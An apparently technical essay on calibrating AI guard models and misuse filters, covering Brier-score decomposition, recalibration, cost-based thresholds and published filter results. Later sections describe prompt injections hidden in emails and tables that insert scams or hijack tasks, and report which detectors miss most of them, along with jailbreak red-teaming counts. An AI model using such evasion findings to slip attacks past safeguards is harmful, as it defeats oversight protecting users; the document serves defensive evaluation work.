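Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed none of their verdicts, so Llama would still flag 85% of harmless items. Llama belongs in the fourth row of the table of diagnoses, and rescaling cannot raise its resolution.

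Retraining can raise resolution. Hu also tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of the same model that its developers had trained to reason before answering. It flagged 17% of the harmless items and missed 21% of the harmful ones, with an ECE of 0.109. The resolution of its verdicts works out at 0.098, compared with 0.003 for the original.

### LLaDA-Guard

*Safety Reconstructed* introduces LLaDA-Guard, a guard model that computes harm scores by hiding some of the words in a message and restoring them. It measures how well it can do this when the message is labeled "safe" and again when it is labeled "unsafe". If the words are easier to restore under "unsafe", the harm score is above 0.5. The conversion to a probability assumes that half of all messages are harmful, so the scores would be too high for traffic with a much lower base rate.

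In a comparison of 13 guard models on seven datasets, LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, at 0.0875. WildGuard averaged 0.1091 and the largest Qwen3Guard model averaged 0.1384.

One of the datasets, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". On this dataset, ECE can be close to the false alarm rate. WildGuard flagged 23.0% of the prompts and had an ECE of 23.8%, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% and had an ECE of 7.0%. Without PHTest, the average ECE is 0.077 for LLaDA-Guard, 0.088 for WildGuard and 0.122 for Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard still has the lowest average, but its lead over WildGuard is half as large as when PHTest is included.

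The paper also measures the overconfident error rate, the share of messages that a model misclassifies with a confidence above 90%. It plots these rates instead of listing them. LLaDA-Guard's rate is among the low ones, and Qwen3Guard's is substantially higher. These errors matter for a misuse filter because an operator is unlikely to send a confident verdict to a reviewer.

Qwen3Guard, however, ranks messages slightly better than LLaDA-Guard. Its average area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking where 100 is best, was 94.1, compared with 92.7 for LLaDA-Guard. This suggests that Qwen3Guard belongs in the second row of the table, with good resolution and poor reliability. After recalibration, it might have a better Brier score than LLaDA-Guard, but the paper doesn't test this, and the ranking measure is not the same as resolution.

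The class counts of the datasets imply an average uncertainty between about 0.15 and 0.19, which is the average Brier score of a constant forecast of each dataset's base rate. LLaDA-Guard's average Brier score of 0.0845 is about half that. The 2B version of Granite Guardian scored 0.207, worse than the constant forecast, but its ranking score of 81.4 shows that it can distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones. Much of its problem is that its scores are too high, since it flagged 72% of the harmless prompts in PHTest.

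### Scores from a guard model that reasons

Na tested a reasoning guard model that gave almost all its scores at 0 or 1, so moving the threshold would change few of its verdicts. Comparison with Na's own model, ResponseGuard, suggests that the reasoning model's scores are a bigger problem than its verdicts.

ResponseGuard gives a harm score directly, without written reasoning. Its F1 on harmful answers was 77.3 and the reasoning model's was 76.6, so their verdicts were about equally good. But the reasoning model puts nearly all messages into two groups, so its resolution can hardly exceed that of a plain yes or no. ResponseGuard's scores are spread out and fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling.

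When a model's scores are spread out, an operator can send the doubtful cases to reviewers. ResponseGuard was wrong in 17.2% of all cases but in only 5.5% of the half where it was most confident, so it was wrong in about 29% of the other half, where reviewers would be most useful. If nearly all of a model's scores are at 0 or 1, an operator has almost no basis for separating doubtful cases from the rest.

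Na's results suggest that running the reasoning model several times and averaging its verdicts would do little to produce graded scores. When Na had the model write new reasoning for the same input, the verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. Na tested only one reasoning model and its efficiency-tuned variant, and ResponseGuard uses a different base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

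### Training on paraphrases

A guard model may give very different scores to sentences with the same meaning. In an example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), a refusal that began with an apology had a safety score of 0.98, while a refusal to "engage in unsafe conversations" had a score of 0.41.

To reduce this inconsistency, they had a language model paraphrase each answer and discard paraphrases that changed its meaning. They then trained the guard model to give all remaining versions the same score, without using any harm labels. The simplest target, the average score of the versions, tended to push all scores towards "safe", so they chose a target that depended on the outliers. For instance, if a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest, the target was close to the scores of the less safe majority.

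They measured calibration on BeaverTails, a dataset of answers with human labels:

| Guard model | Original ECE | Temperature scaling only | Paraphrase training only | Both | Accuracy before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.287 | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.120 | 68.4%, 71.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.174 | 0.182 | 0.118 | 72.5%, 74.6% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 0.073 | 80.1%, 80.5% |
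| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.130 | 0.045 | 81.2%, 83.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.484 | 0.322 | 0.428 | 0.220 | 47.8%, 49.0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.484 | 0.385 | 0.444 | 0.237 | 47.6%, 48.6% |

For Llama Guard, paraphrase training reduced ECE about as much as temperature scaling, and the two together more than halved it. Granite Guardian started out better calibrated, and paraphrase training alone increased its ECE. The smaller Granite model was best calibrated without either method.

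The gain in accuracy is compatible with higher resolution but doesn't prove it. Pinneri and Louizos argue that the gain must come from a change in what the models have learned, since temperature scaling never changes a verdict at a threshold of 0.5. But moving all scores up or down by the same amount can also raise accuracy at a fixed threshold, without changing their ranking. Comparing AUROC before and after training would provide better evidence.

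ShieldGemma shows how much such a shift could matter. Its accuracy of 48% is close to the share of safe answers in BeaverTails, which suggests that it called almost everything safe. Yet in *Safety Reconstructed*, the 2B version had a ranking score of 86.8 on the same benchmark, where random scores would get about 55. Its scores are quite informative but far too low. Temperature scaling can raise them towards 0.5 but not past it, so this model needs a correction that can raise them further. The low scores may be partly due to how the tests used the model, since ShieldGemma checks only one policy at a time. Liu and colleagues left it out of their study for that reason.

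### A rough split from published figures

Some papers report enough to estimate all three terms. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) test their company's detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material such as emails to make an AI system misbehave) on 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks. After isotonic regression, ECE fell 80%, from 0.0081 to 0.0016, but the Brier score fell only about 3%, from 0.0158 to 0.0153.

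The paper doesn't state the base rate directly, but it reports that calling every prompt an attack would give an F1 of 84.44%. Let b be the base rate. Calling everything an attack has a recall of 1 and a precision of b, so

F1 = 2b / (1 + b) = 0.8444, and b = 0.731

Uncertainty is therefore 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197. If isotonic regression removed nearly all of the miscalibration, the terms are approximately:

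| Term | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.0005 | Fall in the Brier score |
| Resolution | 0.1815 | Uncertainty minus the recalibrated Brier score |
| Uncertainty | 0.1968 | Base rate |
| Brier score | 0.0158 | Reliability − resolution + uncertainty |

About 97% of the original Brier score is refinement, which recalibration cannot reduce. The large fall in ECE is a real improvement in calibration, but miscalibration accounted for only about 3% of the original score.

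The estimate of reliability depends on how Goehausen and Sousa fitted the isotonic regression. They explain in detail how they kept the detector's training and test data apart, but not which data they used for this fit. If they fitted and tested the regression on the same predictions, the reported improvement is overstated. The overstatement should be small with so many prompts, but the improvement itself is also small.

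The resolution of 0.1815, or 92% of uncertainty, also looks better than it would on ordinary traffic, because some of the benchmarks contain only attacks and two contain only harmless prompts (1,310 in total). A detector that could only recognise prompts from these two benchmarks could give them a score of 0 and every other prompt a score of 0.82, the attack rate among those other prompts. Its scores would be perfectly calibrated and its resolution would be 0.065, a third of the uncertainty, although it could not tell an attack from a harmless prompt within any single benchmark.

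Results for individual benchmarks help detect this. With one threshold for all data, the detector had an F1 of 97.4% overall but 74.6% on ILION-Bench, whose role-playing prompts are unlike the rest. Calculating Murphy's three terms separately for each mixed benchmark would show whether the low F1 there came from poorly calibrated scores or poor ranking.

### Resolution is missing from guard-model tests

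No published test of a guard model appears to report resolution. The closest substitutes are the Brier score and measures of ranking such as F1 and AUROC. Huang and colleagues and *Safety Reconstructed* both present the Brier score as a measure of calibration, although it also reflects resolution.

Researchers in related fields already report the terms. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), for example, gives all three terms for an Opus model's forecasts about prediction markets. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to models that make fast decisions, recommends the calibration term of the Brier score over ECE when scores control safety measures. It describes this term as bin-free, but estimating it from continuous scores still requires bins or a fitted curve.

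Hu released the verdicts of four guard models and several general-purpose models on every item in *Safety-Flag*, along with confidence scores where available. Anyone can use these files to calculate reliability and resolution on the same items without running the models again.

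## Recalibrating the scores and setting the threshold

When a filter has good resolution but poor reliability, the operator fits a formula that turns the old scores into more reliable ones, then chooses the score at which to start blocking. Recalibration comes first because a threshold calculated from the severity of each kind of mistake works only if the scores near it are close to the true harm rates.

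### Recalibration formulas

The usual formulas are simplest in log-odds. A message with harm score p has log-odds

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

so a score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a score of 0.90 has 2.2 and a score of 0.01 has −4.6. If a guard model computes its score from two label tokens, z is the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe". Each method below gives new log-odds z′, and the new score is 1 / (1 + exp(−z′)).

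| Method | New log-odds z′ | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | z / T | Labelled messages, to fit T |
| Platt scaling | αz + β | Labelled messages, to fit α and β |
| Contextual calibration | z − z₀ | The model's log-odds z₀ for a blank message |
| Batch calibration | z − ln(p̄ / (1 − p̄)) | The average harm score p̄ of an unlabelled batch |

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the shift β, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* points out. It became popular after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) showed that a neural network's calibration can get worse while its error rate improves, and that this one-parameter method was often the most effective fix.

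The example filter needs the shift because all three of its scores are too high. A temperature above 1 would lower the score of 0.90 but raise the other two, and a temperature below 1 would do the opposite. The Brier score is lowest at a temperature of about 0.57, which changes the scores to 0.0003, 0.08 and 0.98 but lowers reliability only from 0.0026 to 0.0015. Platt scaling with α = 1.05 and β = −1.40 gives 0.002, 0.054 and 0.71, which are almost exactly the true harm rates.

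Batch calibration needs no labels, but it relies on harmful and harmless messages being about equally common. The example filter's average score is 0.043, so the formula would change its three scores to 0.18, 0.85 and 0.995, raising the Brier score from 0.012 to 0.092. Liu and colleagues suspect that uneven shares of harmful messages also explain why batch calibration did poorly in their tests.

### What recalibration leaves alone

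All four formulas are strictly increasing if T and α are positive, so a message that scored higher than another still does. The groups in Murphy's formula therefore contain the same messages as before, with the same harm rates. Only the score p_k of each group changes, so reliability changes and resolution does not. The AUROC also stays the same.

With continuous scores, recalibration can still change the estimate of resolution, because it may move messages from one fixed bin to another. To compare a filter before and after recalibration, an operator should group the messages the same way in both calculations.

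Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, but it can make them equal. Suppose the example filter's middle level were two levels of 400 messages each, with true harm rates of 4% and 6%. Reviewers label 100 messages at each level and happen to find five harmful ones at the lower level and four at the higher. Isotonic regression then merges the levels and gives both a score of 0.045. Merging them loses 0.000008 of resolution, less than 0.1% of the total. The loss is small because isotonic regression tends to merge levels with similar harm rates, although a small sample can make it merge levels that differ more.

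Raising resolution takes new information or a better model. Cunningham and colleagues added new information by combining a probe, the type of classifier that Anthropic uses as its first stage, with a separate classifier made from a language model. On about 7,000 exchanges in which testers tried to extract dangerous information, this combination let fewer attacks through than either classifier alone, and it also did better than a combination of two separate classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the separate classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, which suggests that the probe detected something they missed.

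### A change of base rate

The example filter shows how much a change in base rate can affect calibration. At a base rate of 2%, it gives a score of 0.01 to 9% of harmful messages and 91.7% of harmless ones. Suppose an operator tests it on a balanced benchmark with 5,000 messages of each kind, and these percentages stay the same. The bottom level then holds 450 harmful messages and 4,583 harmless ones, so its harm rate rises from 0.2% to 9%.

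| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate at score 0.01 | 0.2% | 9% |
| Harm rate at score 0.20 | 5% | 72% |
| Harm rate at score 0.90 | 71% | 99% |
| Reliability | 0.003 | 0.044 |
| Resolution | 0.010 | 0.178 |
| Uncertainty | 0.020 | 0.250 |
| Brier score | 0.012 | 0.116 |
| Skill score | 0.37 | 0.54 |

All three scores are too high for live traffic but too low for the benchmark. If the operator recalibrated the filter on the benchmark, the new scores would be 0.09, 0.72 and 0.99, and their Brier score on live traffic would be 0.054, more than four times that of the original scores. With a threshold of 0.5, the recalibrated filter would block the middle level as well as the top one, and false blocks would rise from 58 to 818.

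The remedy is to correct the odds. Let b₀ be the base rate at which the scores are calibrated and b₁ the base rate of the new traffic:

new odds = old odds × [b₁ / (1 − b₁)] / [b₀ / (1 − b₀)]

Changing the base rate from 50% to 2% divides the odds by 49. A score of 0.72 has odds of 2.57, which become 0.052, so the corrected score is 0.05. The correction subtracts the same amount from every score's log-odds, so it also leaves the ranking unchanged.

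The correction requires scores calibrated at b₀. If the operator applied it to the original score of 0.20 without first recalibrating on the benchmark, the result would be 0.005, a tenth of the true rate.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the formula from Bayes' rule and states its main assumption, that the base rate changes but the mix of messages within each class does not. Misuse-filter benchmarks often violate this assumption because their harmless messages are unusually hard. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. If a benchmark contains mostly such questions, no correction for the base rate will make its scores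 fit ordinary traffic.

Comparing AUROCs is a partial check on whether two sets of messages differ only in their base rate. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) shows that if they do, the AUROC is the same on both. A clear difference in AUROC therefore means that something else has changed, although equal values don't prove that nothing else has.

Tasche mainly studies a harder case from credit risk, in which a bank has an estimate of the overall default rate but no outcomes for individual borrowers. An operator who knows only the base rate of harm is in the same position. Many sets of scores average 2%, so the base rate alone does not determine the right ones. Multiplying the example filter's scores by 0.02/0.043 gives 0.005, 0.09 and 0.42. Shifting its log-odds by −1.46 gives 0.002, 0.055 and 0.68. Both sets average 2%, but the shifted scores are much closer to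 the true rates. The shift works here because the invented filter happens to behave like one calibrated for a base rate of about 8%.

### A threshold from the costs of mistakes

Let C_false be the cost of blocking a harmless message and C_miss the cost of passing a harmful one. If a message has a probability p of being harmful, blocking it costs (1 − p) × C_false on average and passing it costs p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper if

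p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is as bad as nine false blocks, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

Correct decisions can have costs too. In Elkan's general version, C_false is the cost of blocking a harmless message minus the cost of passing it, and C_miss is the cost of passing a harmful message minus the cost of blocking it. Elkan warns against measuring these costs from different baselines. In a well-known dataset on bank loans, the cost to the bank is listed as 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same amount of money whoever applied, so the two costs should be equal.

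How bad an error is also varies between messages. Elkan's example is a credit card company that loses the amount of each fraudulent payment it approves, so it should use a lower threshold for large payments. A misuse filter could similarly use a separate threshold for each type of harm. If passing a request about a dangerous pathogen is as bad as 10,000 false blocks, the threshold is about 0.0001. A filter that reports its scores to two decimals cannot apply such a threshold.

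The next table shows how much the operator of the example filter loses through miscalibration. The operator calculates the threshold from the formula and applies it to either the original scores or the recalibrated scores of 0.002, 0.05 and 0.71. The unit is the loss from one false block.

| Cost of a miss | Threshold | Total cost, original scores | Total cost, recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
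| 1 | 0.5 | 116 | 116 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 980 | 580 |
| 49 | 0.02 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| 199 | 0.005 | 9,800 | 4,400 |

With a threshold of 0.1 and the original scores, the filter blocks both the middle and top levels, producing 818 false blocks and 18 misses, for a total loss of 980 units. After recalibration, it blocks only the top level, producing 58 false blocks and 58 misses, for a total loss of 580 units.

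In two of the four rows, recalibration saves nothing. Hu and Wu (2024) explain why in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*. Miscalibration changes a decision only if the threshold lies between the score and the true rate. In their example, a forecaster says 40% when the chance of rain is 20% and 60% when it is 80%. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% would make the same decisions with perfectly calibrated forecasts.

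The last row of the table shows the opposite case. The example filter's bottom score of 0.01 has the smallest gap from its true harm rate, 0.002, and this error hardly affects the reliability term. But it causes the greatest loss for an operator who sets the threshold at 0.005. The filter then blocks all 10,000 messages, because the bottom score is above the threshold even though the true rate is below it.

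Hu and Wu also prove limits on the worst loss that miscalibration can cause across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. This worst loss is at least Murphy's reliability term and at most twice the term's square root. For the example filter, it is between 0.0026 and 0.10. This range is wide, so an operator with a particular decision in mind would do better to calculate the loss directly, as in the table.

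An operator with a fixed threshold doesn't need calibrated scores everywhere. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that the scores only need to be on the same side of the threshold as the true rates. If the base rate is uncertain, the scores have to be right over a wider range. Suppose the example filter's recalibrated scores are correct at a base rate of 2%, but the real base rate could be anywhere from 1% to 4%. A message with a true probability of 0.1 would then have a score between about 0.05 and 0.18.

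### Thresholds that depend only on ranking

Many operators choose the threshold so that the filter blocks a fixed share of harmless traffic, rather than calculating it from the harm each kind of error does. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, allowed their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The filter's decisions then depend only on how it ranks messages. If a strictly increasing function is applied to all the scores, the threshold moves with them and the filter blocks the same messages, so the reliability term has no effect on its decisions.

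A fixed budget still implies a judgement, which can be hard to see, about how bad a miss is compared with a false block. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on the share of ordinary prompts flagged and 5 on the share of attacks missed. Because the weights apply to rates, how they compare a single miss with a single false block depends on how common attacks are. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, there are 999 ordinary prompts for every attack, so the weights treat a miss as about 100 times as bad as a false block, even though the weight on the false-positive rate is ten times as large. At a base rate of 2%, they would treat a miss as only about five times as bad.

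Calibration matters more when an operator uses the scores for something other than a single cut-off, such as deciding which messages to escalate for review. Suppose the loss is 9 units for a miss, 1 for a false block, and 0.2 for a review, which always finds the right answer. If a message has probability p of being misuse, passing it has an expected loss of 9p and blocking it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so review has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.022 and 0.80. The example filter's top level has an original score of 0.90, which is above this range, so the filter blocks all 200 messages at that level, for a loss of 58 units. With the recalibrated score of 0.71, the messages go to review, for a loss of 40.

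Kramár and colleagues built a cascade of this kind. It passes prompts with low probe scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to a language model. When the cascade sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its measured error was lower than that of the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide. The team tuned both thresholds on labelled data, so they didn't need calibrated scores. But the operator has to repeat this tuning whenever the costs change, whereas with calibrated scores they only have to recalculate two fractions.

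Calibration also matters when combining filters. Suppose one filter gives a message a score of 0.90 and another gives it 0.20. Averaging their log-odds gives a combined score of 0.60, and a threshold of 0.5 would block the message. If the first filter is overconfident, and only 71% of the messages it scores at 0.90 are misuse, the combined score should be 0.44 and the message should pass. Weights and thresholds fitted to labelled data can compensate for a wrong temperature or a constant shift in either filter, but a fixed rule such as a plain average cannot.

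If the scores are calibrated, an operator can also estimate how many harmful messages get through by summing the scores of all the messages that pass, without labelling any of them. With a threshold of 0.5, the example filter's original scores give an estimate of 9,000 × 0.01 + 800 × 0.20 = 250 harmful messages. The true number is 58, which is also the sum of the recalibrated scores.

This estimate fails if the base rate changes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that scores need recalibration for the new traffic before their average can show the share of positive cases. If the base rate doubled to 4%, the example filter's scores, still calibrated for 2%, would average only 3.0%. A method called SLD corrects this by treating the average as a new base rate, adjusting the scores with the odds formula, and repeating. The next two estimates are 3.6% and 3.8%, and the sequence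 approaches 4%. Like the odds formula, SLD assumes that only the base rate has changed.

### Murphy curves

A Murphy curve shows how a filter performs at each threshold, whereas the Brier score averages over all thresholds. Dimitriadis and colleagues define the curve using a number θ between 0 and 1 that sets both the threshold and the relative penalties for errors. The penalty is 2θ for a false block and 2(1 − θ) for a miss, so θ = 0.1 again means that a miss is nine times as bad as a false block. The height of the curve at θ is the average penalty per message when the filter blocks every message that scores above θ. At θ = 0.5, this is the share of wrong decisions. The area under the whole curve is the Brier score.

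The table gives points on the curve for the example filter's original scores, recalibrated scores and block-or-pass scores of 0, 0 and 1.

| Version | θ = 0.005 | θ = 0.02 | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.8 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0098 | 0.0068 | 0.0196 | 0.0116 | 0.0116 | 0.0123 |
| Recalibrated | 0.0044 | 0.0068 | 0.0116 | 0.0116 | 0.0080 | 0.0097 |
| Block or pass | 0.0116 | 0.0116 | 0.0116 | 0.0116 | 0.0116 | 0.0116 |

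The curve for the recalibrated scores is never above the curve for the original scores, and the area between the two is the reliability term. This area comes entirely from the ranges where miscalibration changes a decision: 0.002 to 0.01, 0.05 to 0.20 and 0.71 to 0.90.

The original and block-or-pass curves cross. Block or pass has the better Brier score, but the original scores are much better at θ = 0.02, where a miss is 49 times as bad as a false block. The Brier score gives little weight to such low values of θ. Only 10% of the area under the original curve lies below θ = 0.1, and the other 90% applies to operators who consider a miss less than nine times as bad as a false block.

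The same thing happens with real forecasts. In the solar flare comparison by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the Korean forecasts had a better Brier score than the Dublin ones, but the Dublin forecasts had the lower loss at thresholds up to about 0.30. A user who considers a missed flare much worse than a false alarm should prefer the Dublin forecasts, even without recalibration.

Medical researchers have criticised the Brier score for averaging over thresholds that no doctor would use. In response, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, propose averaging only over a plausible range from a lower limit l to an upper limit u. Their method moves any score below l up to l and any score above u down to u, and treats the outcomes 0 and 1 in the same way. The average height of the Murphy curve over the range is then

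[mean of (y − limited score)² − mean of (y − limited outcome)²] / (u − l)

If the operator considers a miss between 19 and 99 times as bad as a false block, the threshold range is 0.01 to 0.05. The curve's average height over that range is 0.0084 for the original scores and 0.0116 for block or pass, the opposite of their order under the ordinary Brier score.

Flores and colleagues found a similar reversal among models that predict breast cancer. Doctors disagree about when to offer preventive treatment, but the suggested thresholds all lie between a risk of 1.66% and 3%. One model, trained to focus on a 2% threshold, had a Brier score of 0.0415, much worse than the other models' 0.0263. Over that range of thresholds, however, it scored 0.000545 and the others scored 0.000662, so it was the best choice for this decision.

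The limits have to come from a judgement about how serious each kind of error is, and a narrow range makes the result depend heavily on that judgement. Plotting the whole curve lets an operator check whether a small change in the limits would favour a different filter.

### What laboratories publish about live filters

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports the most detailed figures. Its filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. This is about 19 conversations, so chance alone could have moved the figure by a few tenths of a point in either direction.

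For the later filters, Cunningham and colleagues published both refusal rates on real traffic and the results of attacks by paid testers. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when, for more than five of eight forbidden questions, an attack got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Filter | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
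| Separate filters for question and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter that scores the answer with its question | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of language models | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The production system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but finding only one in 198,000 attempts could be luck. At the rate of the separate filters, that many attempts would have led to about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. The production system's computing overhead is also just 3.5% of that of the separate filters.

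The refusal rate of 0.05% limits how many harmless exchanges the system can block, but it doesn't show how many of the blocked exchanges were harmful. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of the blocks could be correct. If harmful exchanges were more common, most of the blocks could be correct.

Kramár and colleagues published error rates for Google's probes on test sets, and their findings informed the filters that Google uses in Gemini. The selected probe missed 8.6% of plain attacks and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Their main results don't include a measure of calibration.

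OpenAI also uses a cascade, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Its first stage for biology judges whether the content is about biology. Such a score can work well for deciding what to escalate, but even a perfectly calibrated probability that a message is about biology is not a probability of harm.

Anthropic's more recent *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. The company expected many false positives but considered them acceptable because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Blocked requests went to a less capable model instead of getting no answer. In the threshold formula, C_miss was very high and the fallback model reduced C_false, both of which lower the threshold. Anthropic did not give numbers for C_miss or C_false.

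Anthropic chose a wider safety margin against cyber misuse for Fable 5.1 because the model had become more capable at cyber tasks. It expected its classifiers to keep blocking some benign requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the company as working to reduce false alarms while keeping its strict approach.

Even simple operating figures are hard to compare. Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. Despite the headline, the figure covers all triggers, not just greetings. This looks like up to 100 times the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, but a session can contain many requests, and Fable's filters cover more subjects.

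No AI lab appears to publish a calibration error, Brier score or reliability term for a live misuse filter. This is understandable when a lab sets the threshold to keep false positives under a fixed limit, because the decision to block then depends only on how the scores rank the traffic. But outsiders can't work out from refusal rates and counts of successful attacks how often traffic with a given score is harmful, so they can't estimate how much harmful traffic these filters let through.

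## Confident misses that the pooled terms hide

An operator can overlook dangerous misses even with correct labels for all traffic, because Murphy's terms weight each score level by its share of the traffic. A confident miss (a harmful message with a harm score near 0) has the same score level as thousands of harmless messages.

### How harmless traffic dilutes confident misses

Suppose that 20 of the harmless messages at the example filter's bottom level were harmful instead, and nothing else changed.

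| | Original traffic | 20 more confident misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages at score 0.01 | 18 | 38 |
| Miss rate with a threshold of 0.20 | 9% | 17% |
| Reliability | 0.00258 | 0.00255 |
| Resolution | 0.00989 | 0.00981 |
| Uncertainty | 0.01960 | 0.02152 |
| Brier score | 0.01229 | 0.01425 |

The miss rate nearly doubles, but reliability improves slightly because the bottom score of 0.01 was too high for a harm rate of 0.2%, and the extra misses bring the true rate closer to it. The Brier score gets 16% worse, but almost all of the increase is in uncertainty, which depends on the traffic, not the filter. The figures would be the same whether the 20 messages were insults or requests for help with a pathogen.

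Biswas (2026) proves a general version of this for expected calibration error (ECE) in *Confidently Wrong*. If m of N messages are missed attacks, each with a score of at most e, then the average distance between the score and 1 on those attacks is at least 1 − e, however much other traffic there is. In the pooled ECE, which covers all traffic, each attack adds 1/n to the harm rate of a bin of n messages, and the bin has a weight of n/N. Each attack can therefore change the ECE by at most 1/N, and all m attacks together by at most m/N. This limit approaches zero as harmless traffic grows and m stays the same.

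In the table, the 20 extra misses improve the ECE when they should worsen it, lowering it by the full 20/10,000 = 0.002, from 0.023 to 0.021.

### Three prompt-injection detectors

Biswas tested three published detectors of prompt injection: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, then kept that threshold for five test sets. One contained direct injections, one jailbreaks, and one only harmless prompts with suspicious words. In the other two, the injections were instructions at the end of emails or tables. Some of these instructions inserted scams or misinformation, and others hijacked the task, for instance by making the model answer in emojis.

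The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the test set. The table shows some of the results. "Attack-only error" is the average distance between an attack's score and 1.

| Detector | Attacks | Missed | AUROC | Pooled ECE | Attack-only error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Guard-2 86M | Jailbreaks | 1% | 0.993 | 0.028 | 0.059 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 86M | Scams and misinformation in documents | 22% | 0.894 | 0.062 | 0.907 |
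| Prompt-Guard-2 86M | Hijacking in documents | 69% | 0.625 | 0.159 | 0.997 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 22M | Hijacking in documents | 97% | 0.585 | 0.159 | 0.995 |
| ProtectAI-v2 | Hijacking in documents | 69% | 0.424 | 0.239 | 0.850 |

Biswas also introduces a severity measure, the average of one minus the score over the missed attacks. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. The misses were confident, but severity was bound to be high because a missed attack always scores below the threshold, and the thresholds were only 0.004 to 0.028. With a threshold of 0.004, severity cannot be lower than 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks had average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, well below the thresholds in most cases.

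Many of the missed attacks also worked. When Biswas ran the injected documents through two small open-weight models, 41% and 43% of the attacks succeeded. The attacks that the two larger detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught.

### Is the attack-only error a calibration error?

Biswas's clearest example is the second row, where the pooled ECE is low (0.062) but the attack-only error is very high (0.907). Biswas concludes that the detector is severely miscalibrated on attacks. But the attack-only error has the same problem as tests with only harmful prompts, because even a calibrated filter must give low scores to attacks that it can't tell from harmless messages.

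We can separate the two causes. With the same symbols as in Murphy's formula,

attack-only error = refinement / b + (1/b) Σ (n_k/N) h_k(h_k − p_k)

The second part is zero for a calibrated filter, so the first part is the error that remains after perfect recalibration. For the example filter, the first part is 0.00971/0.02 = 0.49, which equals the ECE of the recalibrated scores on harmful messages alone.

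The test set in Biswas's example contains 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. A filter that scored every document at the base rate of 0.072 would be calibrated, with a pooled ECE of 0, but useless. Its attack-only error would be 0.93, slightly worse than the detector's.

The detector is nevertheless miscalibrated, as its published error rates show. At its threshold it flagged 47 of the attacks and about 113 of the harmless documents, so attacks made up 29% of what it flagged and 1.9% of the rest. Replacing its scores with these two rates would lower the attack-only error from 0.91 to 0.77, so at least 0.14 of the error comes from scores that are too low. Most or all of the remaining 0.77 comes from the detector's limited ability to separate attacks from harmless documents, although its full scores may contain more information than its verdicts.

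Biswas could have found the problem from the pooled terms by comparing them with uncertainty. The detector's mean squared error on attacks was 0.893, so the attacks alone add 0.893 × 0.072 = 0.064 to the Brier score. A constant forecast of the base rate would score 0.066, which is the uncertainty term. The detector's skill score is therefore at most 0.04, which any operator would recognize as poor. Adding ten times as many harmless documents with scores near 0 would shrink the Brier score and uncertainty by about the same factor and leave the skill score at 0.10 or less. Dividing by uncertainty therefore undoes most of the dilution by harmless traffic, but it does not reveal a few grave misses among many attacks that the filter catches.

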